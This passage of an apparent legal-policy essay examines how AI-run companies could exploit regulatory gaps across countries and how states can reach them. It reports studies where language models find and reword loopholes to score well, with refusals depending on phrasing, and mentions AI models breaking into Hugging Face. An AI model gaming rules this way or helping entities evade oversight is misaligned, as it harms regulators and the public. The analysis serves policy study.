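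### What holds arbitrage back

Legal constraints include anti-avoidance rules. Better planning does not remove them, though it may find arrangements they fail to cover.

Fleischer observes that sophisticated companies often accept deals that are more complicated than their commercial purpose requires, because the regulatory saving exceeds the extra transaction costs (what the parties spend on finding, negotiating, drafting and monitoring a deal). Large, established companies do this more aggressively than start-ups, partly because they can afford elite law firms. If AI made this planning cheap, small companies could do it too.

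Professional and ethical constraints on arbitrage come from advisers who worry about their reputation or think a scheme is wrong. According to Pollman, Fleischer considers these constraints "almost trivial" in practice because arbitrage is so common. Replacing lawyers with AI would therefore remove little restraint on ordinary arbitrage. It could matter more for the most aggressive schemes, which a law firm might refuse to be associated with.

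Political constraints apply when a company needs officials' goodwill, for example to get a merger approved. Pollman adds "social licence", meaning public acceptance of how a company behaves. In 2017 London's transport authority refused Uber a new licence, partly because Uber had used software called Greyball to avoid enforcement officials in other places. Uber won a short licence on appeal in 2018, after agreeing to change its London leadership, share traffic data and accept an independent board for its British operations.

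AI planning would not have protected Uber from this reaction. But Pollman points out that the public has to see the arbitrage before it can object, and a group of small AI-run entities with no shared brand would be harder to notice.

Pollman also adds the constraint of bundling, which means that a company can seldom choose one law alone. A move also affects its access to investors, skilled staff and places where its executives want to live. The file-sharing service Kazaa had few such ties. After litigation in the Netherlands, its founders sold the application to a company incorporated in Vanuatu, which had no copyright law. AI control probably weakens bundling more than any other constraint. An AI-run entity has no executives to relocate and may have hardly any staff, so it could choose each law separately more easily than most companies can.

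### When arbitrage pays

Arbitrage is worthwhile if the savings over its lifetime exceed the cost of finding it, setting it up and living with it. Ignoring interest, the condition is:

years × (annual saving − annual friction) > search cost + set-up cost

Suppose a small company could save $60,000 a year for five years, with friction of $20,000 a year. Friction is the extra yearly expense of the arrangement, such as keeping a second set of accounts or using a slower bank. The costs below are illustrative.

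| | Human advisers | AI planner |
|---|---|---|
| Search | $250,000 | $5,000 |
| Set-up | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Saving after friction, five years | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Overall result | $100,000 loss | $145,000 gain |
| Smallest annual saving that covers the costs | $80,000 | $31,000 |

If search were free, the smallest saving worth pursuing would fall only to $30,000, because the company would still have to pay for registrations, bank accounts and filings. Governments can therefore discourage arbitrage by making arrangements expensive to maintain, even if they cannot make them hard to find.

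The number of years the gap stays open matters just as much. Traders tend to close a price gap in a financial market by exploiting it, but the regulatory gaps that Partnoy describes persist, so the company can collect the saving every year. In the example, the human-planned arrangement needs seven and a half years to cover its costs, while the AI-planned one needs less than 17 months. If a legislature closed the gap after two years, the human-planned arrangement would lose money, but the AI-planned one would still make a profit.

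AI could also compare many more arrangements than a lawyer could. If a company can place each of five functions (registration, management, ownership of its model, computing and banking) in any of 50 jurisdictions, it has 50⁵, or 312.5 million, possible arrangements. A lawyer who spent one hour on each would need about 156,000 working years. Reviewing them all with an AI system, at ten cents per arrangement, would cost about $31 million.

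In practice neither would check them all. Shortlisting five jurisdictions for each function leaves 3,125 arrangements. A planner could instead check how each pair of choices interacts, which takes 25,000 checks but might miss gaps that depend on three or more laws. The 312.5 million figure also exaggerates what companies are missing, because most of the combinations are useless and experienced advisers already know the popular havens. A more realistic advantage of AI is speed, since a program could review the alternatives the same day a country changes its law.

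### Finding loopholes without being asked

Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, tested whether a language model would find loopholes that nobody had told it to look for. They built SocioHack, a collection of 72 simulated rule systems. The first 32 are based on real regulations with known loopholes, on subjects such as insider trading, bankruptcy and drug patents. The researchers removed the amendments that later closed those loopholes. Another 20 systems contain planted loopholes, and the last 20 retell those 20 systems in invented worlds, so a model cannot rely on what it knows about real institutions.

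The researchers trained the model by reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to produce the kinds of answers that earned high scores. Each round worked as follows:

1. The model read the rules, its role and the way outcomes earned points, and wrote six plans in ordinary prose.
2. A second AI model, Gemini 3 Flash, translated each plan into actions from a fixed list, worked out the consequences and added up the points. The first model never saw the list.
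3. A plan that broke a rule earned no reward. Other plans earned more the better they scored.
4. The system wrote a new rule against each loophole that had worked and added it to the next round's instructions.

After ten rounds, the model had written 60 plans for each rule system. The researchers then compared the loopholes it found with the amendments they had removed or, in the other systems, with the fixes for the planted loopholes. Recall is the share of these fixes whose loophole the model found. Precision is the share of the model's strategies that matched a fix. The other methods in the table used the same number of plans but did not train the model.

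| Method | Recall, historical | Precision, historical | Recall, planted | Recall, invented worlds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 61.25% | 90.85% | 51.95% | 52.10% |
| Repeated sampling | 53.75% | 84.34% | 44.15% | 60.60% |
| Prompting with the new rules added | 42.81% | 79.32% | 46.46% | 50.92% |
| Evolutionary search | 53.44% | 78.73% | 52.39% | 59.49% |

The model was fairly small, with freely available weights, and it had most of its ability before training. Asking it 60 times recovered more than half of the historical amendments, and training added 7.5 percentage points. In the invented worlds, asking it repeatedly worked better than training it. The model may have read about the historical loopholes, since they are public, but memory does not easily explain its results in the invented worlds.

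The safeguards did not work well. Models often refused a blunt request to hack the rules, but almost never refused when asked to earn a high score. The model flagged only 37% of the loopholes as exploitative when asked to review its own strategies. Such a model would be a poor substitute for a lawyer who declines to help with an abusive scheme, because its refusals depend on how the client words the request.

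Adding rules did not stop the model from finding loopholes either. When Liu and colleagues extended training to 100 rounds in five of the historical systems, new loopholes kept accumulating. Later plans often used the same underlying method as earlier ones but complied with the wording of the new rules. In the drug-patent system, the model found gaps in roughly the order that American law had closed them, in 2003 and 2013, and then found others that bills still before Congress would close.

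These results come from a simulation in which AI models both calculated the outcomes and judged the matches. The AI judge agreed with human reviewers on 93 of 100 sampled pairs, which supports its judgments reasonably well. But finding the right loophole is easier than writing a plan that would work, and an AI judge rated the feasibility of the historical strategies at only about 2.8 out of 4. The study also left out the leading commercial models, which may do better.

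The study has some bearing on cross-border arbitrage because one historical system concerned international tax avoidance and one kind of planted loophole involved switching between sets of rules. But the researchers did not ask any model to search combinations of real countries' laws, so the study is much better evidence that AI can find gaps within a set of rules than that it can combine gaps between countries.

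### Tax shelters and planted errors

Tax law is a more realistic test because its text is long and experts can check the answers. *OpenAI Cribbed Our Tax Example, But Can GPT-4 Really Do Tax?* (2023) describes a proposed system called Shelter Check, which would find tax-avoidance strategies before accountants and lawyers do, so governments could act first. At the time, GPT-4 made mistakes on the team's simpler tax problems.

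The same team later tested newer models in *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?* (Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2025). They assembled 36 known American tax strategies, each of which took at least nine hours of expert work to write up and verify. They gave two models from 2024 the relevant law, the taxpayer's situation and the goal, and asked for a complete strategy. A tax expert gave full marks to 11 of the 36 strategies from OpenAI's o1-preview and seven of the 36 from Anthropic's Claude 3.5. One of the 11 appears to be new, since the researchers found no sign of it in court decisions or official documents.

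Models were worse at recognising strategies that would fail. The team changed one step in each known strategy so that it could not work, then asked three newer models whether the goals were still at least arguably met. That is roughly the standard a disclosed strategy must meet for an American taxpayer to avoid penalties. OpenAI's o3 accepted 12 of the 36 broken strategies, Gemini 2.5 accepted 14 and Claude 4 accepted 20. The researchers had reworded the broken steps until none of the three models called a broken strategy legally correct, so that result is not independent evidence of good judgment. An AI-run entity that relied on such a model could adopt schemes that fail in court and underpay its taxes until an auditor noticed.

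*Can AI expose tax loopholes?* (Fratrič, Holzenberger and Amariles, 2025) instead translated tax rules into code and let simulated agents look for profitable sequences of actions. This makes the legal reasoning easier to check, but translating even a few sections of tax law takes a lot of work, so the method would be hard to extend to 50 countries.

Models did much worse at finding a single hidden error. In *Legal Zero-Days*, Sadler and Sherburn (2025) asked lawyers to make small changes to real statutes that would seriously undermine them. For example, narrowing a definition slightly could legalize conduct the statute was meant to prohibit. The best of six models found the planted error in 10% of attempts, with a margin of error larger than the score. Each puzzle had only one accepted answer and the models got no feedback, which helps explain why they scored so much lower than in SocioHack.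 All of these tests used models from 2025 or earlier, so they probably understate what current models can do.

Tax authorities can use the same technology. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) had 68 AI-related modernisation projects in 2025, 27 of them for enforcement, according to *Balancing Innovation and Oversight* (2025). Blair-Stanek and colleagues gave IRS researchers all 36 strategies and published only five. But a national authority mainly searches its own country's law for gaps that reduce its revenue. A company can search every country's law at once, and no authority has the job of doing the same for the public.

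### One company in five countries

The following hypothetical company sells automated pension advice. The countries are invented, but their rules resemble common ones.

- **A, registration.** A's law governs the company's internal affairs. A licenses financial advisers only if they serve people in A.
- **B, ownership of the model.** A sister company in B owns the AI model and charges the company in A a royalty for using it. B taxes the royalty lightly and does not treat the owner as an adviser, because it has no dealings with savers.
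- **C, computing.** The model runs on rented servers in C. C regulates the operator of the data centre, and renting space there does not give the company a taxable branch.
- **D, customers.** D classifies the service as software, so consumer law applies but no financial licence is necessary.
- **E, customers.** E classifies the service as financial advice but exempts foreign advisers if the customer makes the first contact. The company does not advertise in E.

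The company therefore sells the same service as software in D and as advice in E. Cauble gives a similar example from finance, in which an instrument counts as debt for tax and as equity under the rules on how much capital a bank must hold.

Now suppose the model starts to favour pension funds that pay the company a higher commission.

| Country | What its authorities can see | What they can demand | What they can enforce |
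|---|---|---|---|
| A | The registered name, the local agent and the annual accounts | Filings and fees | Removal from the register |
| B | Who owns the model, and the royalty | Tax returns and evidence that the royalty is a fair price | Tax on the royalty, and seizure of the rights to the model |
| C | The data centre and its customer list | The operator's records and proper data security | Disconnection of the servers |
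| D | Complaints from customers in D | Fair terms, honest advertising and refunds | Blocking the website |
| E | Complaints from customers in E | Proof that customers made the first contact | Withdrawal of the exemption, and blocking the website |

To prove the bias, an investigator would need the model from B, the usage logs from C, the commission records from A and the customers' results from D and E. Each authority has jurisdiction over part of the business, but none can obtain all of this evidence alone. A complaint from a customer in D about a poor pension would look like an isolated case.

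In an abstract quoted in *Riles on Regulatory Arbitrage*, the legal scholar Annelise Riles describes two versions of this problem: conduct beyond any national jurisdiction, and conduct that may fall under several authorities at once. Here, no authority covers the business as a whole, even though each part falls under one. A similar lack of overall oversight helped the Bank of Credit and Commerce International (BCCI) hide large-scale fraud until regulators closed the bank in 1991.

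Giving one authority formal responsibility for the whole group may not be enough. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the US Office of Thrift Supervision nominally oversaw the part of the insurer AIG that later needed rescuing, but its director afterwards compared the agency's role to "a gnat on an elephant".

Several of the five countries could interrupt the business, but the company could recover from most of their actions. If A struck the company off its register, it could register elsewhere. It could transfer ownership of the model out of B by contract before B's authorities seized the model. If C disconnected the servers, the company could start a spare copy of the model in another country.

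The company cannot replace its customers so easily. The step most likely to break the arrangement would be for E to end its exemption and require a licence, granted only if the applicant opens its model, logs and commission records to inspection, wherever it keeps them. The company could then lawfully advise people in E only if it let one authority examine the whole business. D could achieve the same by reclassifying the service as financial advice. Either country would still need a way to stop an unlicensed company from taking payments. The company could also give up its customers in E and keep those in D, so E's rule works best if E is too valuable a market to abandon.

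### The threat of exit

A company that can leave has influence over legislators even if it stays. Suppose a country earns $10 million a year in fees from registered companies and is considering a disclosure rule worth $3 million a year to the public. If legislators expect to lose a fifth of the fees, the rule is still worth passing. If they expect to lose two fifths, the lost fees would exceed the rule's benefit, and they may drop it. No company would leave in that case, so figures on departures would miss this influence.

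Delaware may be a real example. Companies leaving the state have probably cost it very little income, but its legislature still relaxed the rules on controlling shareholders. Fear that more would leave would explain this, although some legislators may have thought the courts had gone too far.

Such pressure may remove wasteful rules, as O'Hara and Ribstein argued, but companies can also use it against rules that protect other people. Pension savers in E, for example, cannot credibly threaten to leave the country over bad automated advice.

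AI could strengthen the threat to relocate in two ways. First, a program could keep the documents for a move to several other countries up to date at little cost. Second, if many AI-run entities used the same model, they might all respond to a new rule in the same way, so legislators who would accept losing one company might have to consider losing hundreds at once.

The threat is strongest against countries that provide something the company can get elsewhere. A would lose its fees, and C would lose the rent paid to its data centre. E is in a better position because the company would lose its customers there if it left. Uber accepted London's conditions in 2018 partly because London was its most valuable European market.

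A small country has less leverage, even over companies that want its customers. If the pension company earned only $200,000 a year in E and a licence there cost $300,000 a year, it would leave, and legislators who wanted people to keep the service might give in. E could gain leverage by sharing a single licence with D and other countries, because the company could then spread the cost over more customers and would lose several markets if it refused.

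## How states reach companies based elsewhere

In the pension example, country E could require a licence but still needed a way to stop an unlicensed company from taking payments. Governments have several ways to reach a company based abroad, most of which depend on something the company has or wants in their country, such as customers, money or an owner.

| Tool | Trigger | Demand | Means of enforcement | Weak point |
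|---|---|---|---|---|
| Condition on market access | Selling to local customers | A licence, information or a safer product | Fines, blocking, a sales ban | The company may leave, or sell unnoticed |
| Effects doctrine | Conduct abroad that does substantial harm at home | Compliance with local law | Judgments and fines | The company may have nothing local to seize |
| General anti-abuse rule | An arrangement made to get a benefit the law did not intend | The tax otherwise due | A new tax bill | Officials must prove abuse case by case |
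| Controlled foreign company rule | A local parent with a lightly taxed foreign subsidiary | Tax on the subsidiary's profits | A bill to the parent | There must be a parent |
| Economic substance rule | Certain businesses registered in a tax haven | Local staff, premises and spending | Fines, removal from the register | The haven earns fees from the companies it checks |
| Asset seizure | Property in the country | Payment of a debt or fine | Court orders to banks and other holders | Money can leave first |
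| Pressure on banks and cloud providers | Use of a provider the state can reach | An end to the service | Penalties against the provider | Other providers may be out of reach |

### Effects at home

Port state control is a condition on market access, since a ship has to pass European inspections to trade with Europe. The effects doctrine goes further because it can apply to a company that doesn't enter the country or sell anything there.

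In *United States v. Alcoa* (1945), foreign aluminium producers agreed production quotas through a Swiss company. An American appeal court held that US competition law covered agreements made abroad if the producers meant to affect imports into the United States and did affect them. The CJEU accepted a similar test in *Intel* (2017), which covers conduct abroad that will foreseeably have immediate and substantial effects in the EU. The requirement that effects be substantial narrows the test, because almost any online business has some effect in every country.

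Courts do not assume that every law applies abroad. In *Morrison v. National Australia Bank* (2010), the US Supreme Court refused to apply American securities fraud law to Australian shares bought in Australia, because Congress had not clearly said that the law applied outside the US. A legislature that wants to regulate foreign companies should therefore say so clearly in the law.

### The EU AI Act

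The EU's AI Act of 2024 applies to some companies based outside the Union. Article 2 covers any provider, meaning a company that develops an AI system or model and puts it on the EU market, wherever the company is based. It also covers foreign providers and users of AI systems if the output is used in the Union. Without the second rule, a German employer could avoid the Act by sending job applications to a contractor in Singapore, whose AI system would rank them there, and receiving only the ranking. Recital 22, part of the Act's preamble, gives such outsourcing as the reason for the rule. The recital refers to output *intended* for use in the Union, while Article 2 has no such limit. A foreign company that did not know its output would be used in Europe could rely on the recital, but the article should prevail if the two conflict.

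If country C in the first lending example were in the EU, the Act could apply to the lender even though it has only borrowers there. The Act classes systems that judge individuals' creditworthiness as high-risk, and a company using one must give competent people the authority to oversee it. This would constrain an AI-run lender, whose hired director only signs documents, but it would not replace a lending licence, because nobody would check the lender's finances.

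Foreign developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, must also appoint a representative in the EU before releasing a model there. Under Article 54, the representative checks that the developer has met its obligations, keeps the technical documents for ten years and answers questions from the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body. If the representative has reason to believe the developer is breaking the rules, it must resign and tell the AI Office why. Developers of openly released models are exempt unless the model poses systemic risks. Friedl (2025) notes that foreign providers of high-risk systems need a representative too.

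An AI-run entity could hire a representative as easily as a nominee director, but the representative's duty to report makes the job riskier for someone who asks no questions. The duty is less useful for collecting money, because the Act's fines for breaches of the model rules fall on the developer, which may have no assets in Europe.

In July 2026 an amendment, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, postponed the rules on high-risk systems. The main dates are now:

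| Rules | Date |
|---|---|
| Original list of banned practices | 2 February 2025 |
| Duties of general-purpose model developers, including the representative | 2 August 2025, enforceable by the Commission since 2 August 2026 |
| Disclosure of AI interactions and labelling of AI content | 2 August 2026, with four more months for older systems to add machine-readable marks |
| Ban on AI systems that make sexual images without consent or child abuse material | 2 December 2026 |
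| High-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring, including the representative | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 |

Developers that released a general-purpose model before August 2025 have until August 2027 to bring it into line.

The Commission can fine model developers up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A lawyer quoted in The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026) points out that refusing an information request is enough for a fine. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026. In September, a Commission spokesman said the Commission could even recall models in extreme cases, according to Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026). A recall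 can end a hosted service but can't stop people from using weights they have already downloaded.

EU regulators are also short of staff. The unit that evaluates models had 36 people when enforcement began, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a recommendation of at least 160 staff for supervising models by 2030. National authorities will handle most high-risk systems, but Gao (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, reports that only eight of the 27 member states had notified the Commission of their contact points by March. A few dozen officials can watch a handful of well-known AI companies, but a small foreign lender run by a downloaded model would mostly be a national authority's responsibility and might go unnoticed for years.

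The Act also exempts research and development before release, which leaves a gap for AI that a company uses only internally. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, argues that companies cannot assume their internal models are outside the Act. The question became urgent after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. OpenAI found that a model it used only internally had the broadest confirmed role in the break-in.

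### Training done abroad

A developer that trains its model in Japan can avoid British copyright claims over the training. The EU's AI Act, by contrast, requires developers to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including copyright owners' right to opt out of data mining. According to Recital 106, this duty applies wherever the training takes place, so that no developer gains an advantage in the EU market from lower copyright standards elsewhere.

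In *Copyright, the AI Act and extraterritoriality* (Wolters Kluwer, 2024), João Pedro Quintais doubts that a recital can extend the EU AI Act's copyright duty to training abroad. Recitals help to interpret a law but cannot create duties, and the Act's binding articles do not mention training abroad. Copyright is also territorial, so the law of the place where the copying happens decides whether it was lawful. If a developer copied everything in Japan and followed Japanese law, it would be odd to fine it for lacking a policy to comply with European copyright law, which never applied to that copying.

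Other scholars regard the recital as a condition for entering the EU market, like a safety standard for imported toys. Eleonora Rosati argues that EU law can cover the copying because it is an essential part of producing a model offered in the EU. Quintais has the better reading of the present text, since copying data and selling a finished model are separate acts in copyright law. But legislators could fix the problem by treating the condition as they treat toy safety standards. They could put it in a binding article and penalise breaches as violations of the AI Act, without calling the copying in Japan an infringement. For now, the EU relies partly on a code of practice that developers sign voluntarily.

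### Tax rules that look past the paperwork

General anti-abuse rules apply to arrangements that follow a law's wording but defeat its purpose. Canadian law stops a buyer who takes control of a company from using its old tax losses against profits from a new business. In *Deans Knight* (2023), an investor used a contract to gain most of the benefits of control over a company with about C$90 million in losses, without buying a majority of the votes. The deal complied with the text, but the Supreme Court of Canada disallowed the deductions under the general anti-abuse rule. Canada strengthened that rule in 2024. It now covers transactions with tax avoidance as one of their main purposes and carries a penalty of 25% of the tax benefit.

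A rule based on purpose is well suited to AI tax planning because it can cover a whole family of plans, including reworded versions like those in the SocioHack experiment. The planner's records might also make purpose easier to prove, if they show, for example, that it compared 3,000 structures and ranked them by tax saved. The tax authority would still need a taxpayer it can enforce the rule against.

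Controlled foreign company rules reach a foreign company by taxing its parent. The British rules in *Cadbury Schweppes* were of this type, and EU law has required every member state to have them since 2019. They generally apply if a parent owns more than half of a foreign subsidiary that pays less than half the tax it would have paid in the parent's country. The rules don't reach a memberless entity, because it has no parent. A legislature could tax the founder instead, but a founder who has really withdrawn no longer receives the profits.

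The EU has pressed the Cayman Islands and other havens to adopt economic substance rules. Since 2019, these rules have required companies in businesses such as banking, shipping and intellectual property to carry out their main income-earning activities locally. A Cayman company must also hold enough board meetings on the islands, with a quorum of directors physically present. An AI-run entity could pay directors to attend, and it may hire a local firm to provide the staff. The first fine for breaking these rules is only about US$12,000. Repeated failure can lead to removal from the register, which matters more to a company that owns valuable assets than to one that can re-register elsewhere.

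### Seizing assets and cutting off services

Brazil used several tools together against the social network X in 2024. X had refused court orders to block certain user accounts and then closed its Brazilian office, leaving no legal representative there. The Supreme Court ordered internet providers to block the site. It also froze the Brazilian bank accounts of Starlink, a satellite internet company, and took about $2 million from them towards X's fines. X then blocked the user accounts, named a representative and paid the remaining fines, and the court let it return after about five weeks.

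Starlink belongs to SpaceX, which in 2024 was still a separate company from X, though Elon Musk controlled both. Taking Starlink's money was effective but legally doubtful, because people usually form separate companies so that one is not liable for the other's debts. A standalone AI-run entity would have no related company whose money a state could take.

States can reach a company that has no assets in their territory by putting pressure on its service providers. In July 2025 the EU imposed sanctions on Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft. Within days Microsoft, an American company, cut off Nayara's email. Nayara sued in Delhi, and Microsoft soon restored the service. The EU and India both had leverage over Microsoft because it does business in both places.

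A bank or cloud provider often stands to lose much more than it earns from a customer, so it may drop one on suspicion. This makes state pressure on these providers powerful against AI-run entities, which need computing all the time. It also harms lawful customers, who may be dropped without a hearing or an explanation.

### Comply, evade or withdraw

Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold describe the contest between a government and a foreign AI company as a game with three main steps:

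1. The government decides whether to regulate.
2. The company complies or evades.
3. If the company evades, the government either tolerates it or steps up enforcement, for example by extending its rules across borders.

A company can comply, evade the rules or leave the market. It is likely to comply when evasion costs more than compliance, or when it fears that the government will escalate. It keeps evading if officials lack the technical skill, foreign help or political will to stop it. It leaves when adapting its product costs more than the market is worth and evasion is no longer attractive.

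A simplified version with invented numbers makes the choice clearer. Compliance costs $4 million a year, and a company caught evading pays $20 million.

| Yearly profit before these costs | Chance of a fine each year | Result of complying | Expected result of evading | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 10% | $6 million | $8 million | Evade |
| $10 million | 30% | $6 million | $4 million | Comply |
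| $3 million | 10% | −$1 million | $1 million | Evade |
| $3 million | 30% | −$1 million | −$3 million | Withdraw |

Better enforcement leads companies to comply in the large market but withdraw from the small one. The table applies only if the government can collect the fine. If an AI-run entity has no assets that the government can seize, a $20 million fine costs it nothing, and evading the rules remains its best choice until the government can cut off its customers or suppliers.

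Lancieri and colleagues cite Google's departure from China over censorship as an example of withdrawal. They also cite Meta, but that example is weaker because China blocked Facebook in 2009. Companies can respond differently to the same rule. After a 2023 Canadian law required large platforms to pay news publishers, Meta removed news from Facebook and Instagram in Canada, while Google agreed to pay C$100 million a year. News was probably worth more to a search engine than to a social network.

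### Binance and the missing headquarters

Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, claimed for years to have no headquarters. Fortune (2023) reports that its founder, Changpeng Zhao, justified this by saying the company was decentralised. At other times, Zhao said its headquarters was wherever he happened to be. According to a statement from the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the claim to have no headquarters implied that a company based nowhere would be subject to no jurisdiction.

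The argument did not help Binance, because its main duties under American law came from serving American customers. According to the IRS's *Binance and CEO plead guilty to federal charges in $4 billion resolution* (2023), serving them required Binance to register as a money services business and maintain controls against money laundering. In 2019 Binance announced that it would block American users, but it quietly kept the most valuable ones. Its executives planned to help them open new accounts in the names of offshore entities, and staff encouraged them to submit information suggesting they were outside the United States. These steps made the scheme evasion rather than arbitrage. Between 2017 and 2022, American users brought Binance more than $1.6 billion in profit.

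The US Commodity Futures Trading Commission sued Binance in March 2023. That November, Binance pleaded guilty to federal crimes, agreed to pay $4.3 billion and accepted an independent monitor for three years. Its chief executive, Changpeng Zhao, also pleaded guilty, resigned and later served four months in prison. President Trump pardoned him in October 2025.

In the CFTC's *Consent Order for Permanent Injunction, Civil Monetary Penalty, and Other Equitable Relief*, the Binance companies accepted the court's jurisdiction for the purposes of the settlement, so the court did not test their claim to be based nowhere. That claim was tested in a separate investor suit, *Williams v. Binance* (2024), in which a federal appeal court let the investors proceed under American securities law. Because Binance named no other country as its home, the court gave more weight to the American servers it rented,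 which were otherwise a weak connection to the United States.

Binance has since chosen a regulator in Abu Dhabi. *Binance receives ADGM approval to provide global services from Abu Dhabi* (Nagraj, 2025) reports that Abu Dhabi's financial centre licensed a Binance exchange, clearing house and broker-dealer, which were due to start regulated business on 5 January 2026. MGX, an Abu Dhabi investor, had put $2 billion into Binance in March 2025, according to *Crypto Exchange Binance Gains Regulatory Win in Abu Dhabi* (Bloomberg, 2025). Binance now has an identifiable supervisor, which is a clear improvement, but the supervisor's government has reasons to want the exchange to prosper.

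The case applies only partly to AI-run entities. Zhao lived in the United Arab Emirates, which has no extradition treaty with the United States, but he flew to Seattle to plead guilty because he had a fortune and a business to protect. Prison does not deter a program, although an entity that needs access to dollars has the same financial reason to settle.

### Software with no owner to sue

Ooki DAO ran a program that let people trade with borrowed money, but it lacked the registration American law requires. The company bZeroX had built the program and in 2021 handed control of it to the DAO, whose token holders voted on changes. One of bZeroX's founders had told them the transfer would protect the project from regulators.

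The CFTC sued the DAO in 2022. It had no address for the DAO, so it delivered the papers through the website's help chat and an online forum. The court held that the DAO was an unincorporated association, a group of people with a common purpose that can be sued under California law. It also required the CFTC to serve the two founders as token holders. Nobody appeared to defend the DAO. In June 2023 the judge ordered it to pay $643,542 and told web hosts and domain registrars to take its site offline.

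The judgment shows that a group cannot escape a court simply by failing to register, but it is a weak precedent because nobody defended the case. The court's reasoning also depends on the people who voted, so a program that nobody votes on may not count as an association.

Tornado Cash was a set of programs on the Ethereum blockchain that mixed many users' cryptocurrency so that outsiders could not trace it. In 2020 its developers gave up the ability to change its central programs. The US Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash in 2022, saying criminals, including North Korean hackers, had used it to launder billions of dollars. GitHub removed the project's code, and Circle, which issues a digital dollar, froze funds at the listed addresses. Use of the service fell sharply at first, but the programs kept running.

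Six Tornado Cash users sued over the sanctions, and in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (November 2024) the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled for them. The sanctions law lets the government block property in which a foreign person or entity has an interest. The court held that Tornado Cash's unchangeable programs were not property, because nobody could own them, control them or exclude others from using them. It accepted that the law had a gap but left Congress to close it. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025, and a month later a court in Texas barred it from imposing them on Tornado Cash again.

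Prosecutors had more success against the developers. In 2024 a Dutch court sentenced Alexey Pertsev to more than five years in prison for money laundering, and he appealed. In August 2025 a New York jury convicted Roman Storm of conspiring to run an unlicensed money transmitting business but could not agree on charges of money laundering and breaking sanctions. Punishing developers may deter others, but it did not stop the programs from running.

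Few AI-run businesses could copy Tornado Cash, because most businesses need staff, supplier contracts or a bank account, and a mixer needs none of these. An AI system also needs chips that someone owns and someone pays for. Bayern's memberless LLC is easier to reach than Tornado Cash because it is a legal person and has its own property. LoPucki expects algorithmic entities to do best in crime, where being hard to catch and impossible to punish helps most. A criminal entity would not apply for a licence or appoint a representative, so conditions on market access would do little against it. Governments would have to rely on police work and on reaching its suppliers and whatever money they could find.

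### Objections to extraterritorial rules

Two states can impose conflicting requirements on the same company. Since 1996, an EU law has forbidden European companies to obey certain American sanctions on Cuba and Iran, so a company trading with both sides can break one law by following the other. Governments may also retaliate against foreign enforcement, as when Trump threatened the EU with substantial tariffs after it fined Google $1 billion under its digital competition rules in July 2026. The Next Web expects enforcement of the AI Act to add to the tension. In *AI regulation* (2025), Lancieri describes a trade-off in which companies can exploit the differences if states accept each other's rules, but must build separate products or leave if every state insists on its own.

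Extraterritorial rules also bind people who had no vote on them. This objection is weak against a condition on sales, since an exporter can decline to sell and a country's voters are entitled to decide what is sold there. It is stronger if a company finds it cheaper to adopt one country's rule everywhere, as Apple did when it switched to the charging port that the EU required, because the rule then affects customers in countries that never chose it. Lancieri and colleagues think this is unlikely with AI in the near future, partly because Meta and Apple have delayed AI products in Europe instead of changing them worldwide. The effects doctrine is harder to defend when a state applies it to conduct that was lawful where it took place and had little effect elsewhere.

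Companies can ignore or abandon small markets. To give them less reason to leave, a small country could accept proof that a company complies with a larger market's rules, such as the EU's, so that compliance would cost the company very little extra. The country would get some protection that it could not have demanded alone, but it would have no say when the larger market changed its rules.

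## Finding out who or what controls a company

Most ways of enforcing the law against a foreign company work better if a government knows who controls it. Brazil took Starlink's money to pay X's fines because it knew that Elon Musk controlled both. A ban on a dishonest lender achieves little if its owner can open another company without anyone noticing.

A company's shareholders on record are often other companies. LoPucki describes how an investigation can fail when police in one country persuade a second country to name a company's shareholders, only to find that these are companies in a third and a fourth country, which may never have recorded any owners. Governments created beneficial ownership registers to identify the people behind such chains.

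### What a register asks for

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that fights money laundering, sets the international standard. It defines a beneficial owner as the natural person who ultimately owns or controls a legal entity. If a woman owns company A, A owns B, and B owns C, she is the beneficial owner of C. In the EU, the usual threshold is 25% of the shares or votes, according to Transparency International EU's *Public Access to Beneficial Ownership Registers in the European Union* (2026). People who control a company by other means also count. LoPucki's example is a non-profit corporation without members whose directors choose their own successors.

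According to guidance that LoPucki quotes, a beneficial owner is always a natural person, because every chain of companies must end with a human. An AI-run entity may have no such human. If nobody qualifies as a beneficial owner, EU rules require the company to name a senior manager, and British rules let it declare that it has none.

| AI-run entity | Likely entry in the register | What the entry leaves out |
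|---|---|---|
| One human owner, who lets an AI system decide | The owner | That an AI system decides |
| Ten equal owners, none of whom intervenes | A senior manager (EU) or nobody (UK) | The AI system, and who can change it |
| Memberless entity with a hired signatory | The signatory or nobody | The AI system, and who can change it |

The entry for the sole owner is still useful, since a court can hold that person responsible. The memberless entity has to either admit that software controls it or falsely name a human. LoPucki expects investigators to catch some of the lies by asking whether the named person could plausibly be in charge, and cites a World Bank study in which front men usually confessed when the police confronted them. But a front man for a program may be able to lead the police only to the program, and may never have met whoever set it up.

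In Britain, a company must identify and report its own controllers, as the UK Government (2026) explained in a letter to a parliamentary committee. At an AI-run entity, the AI system would probably prepare that report.

### Europe closes its public registers

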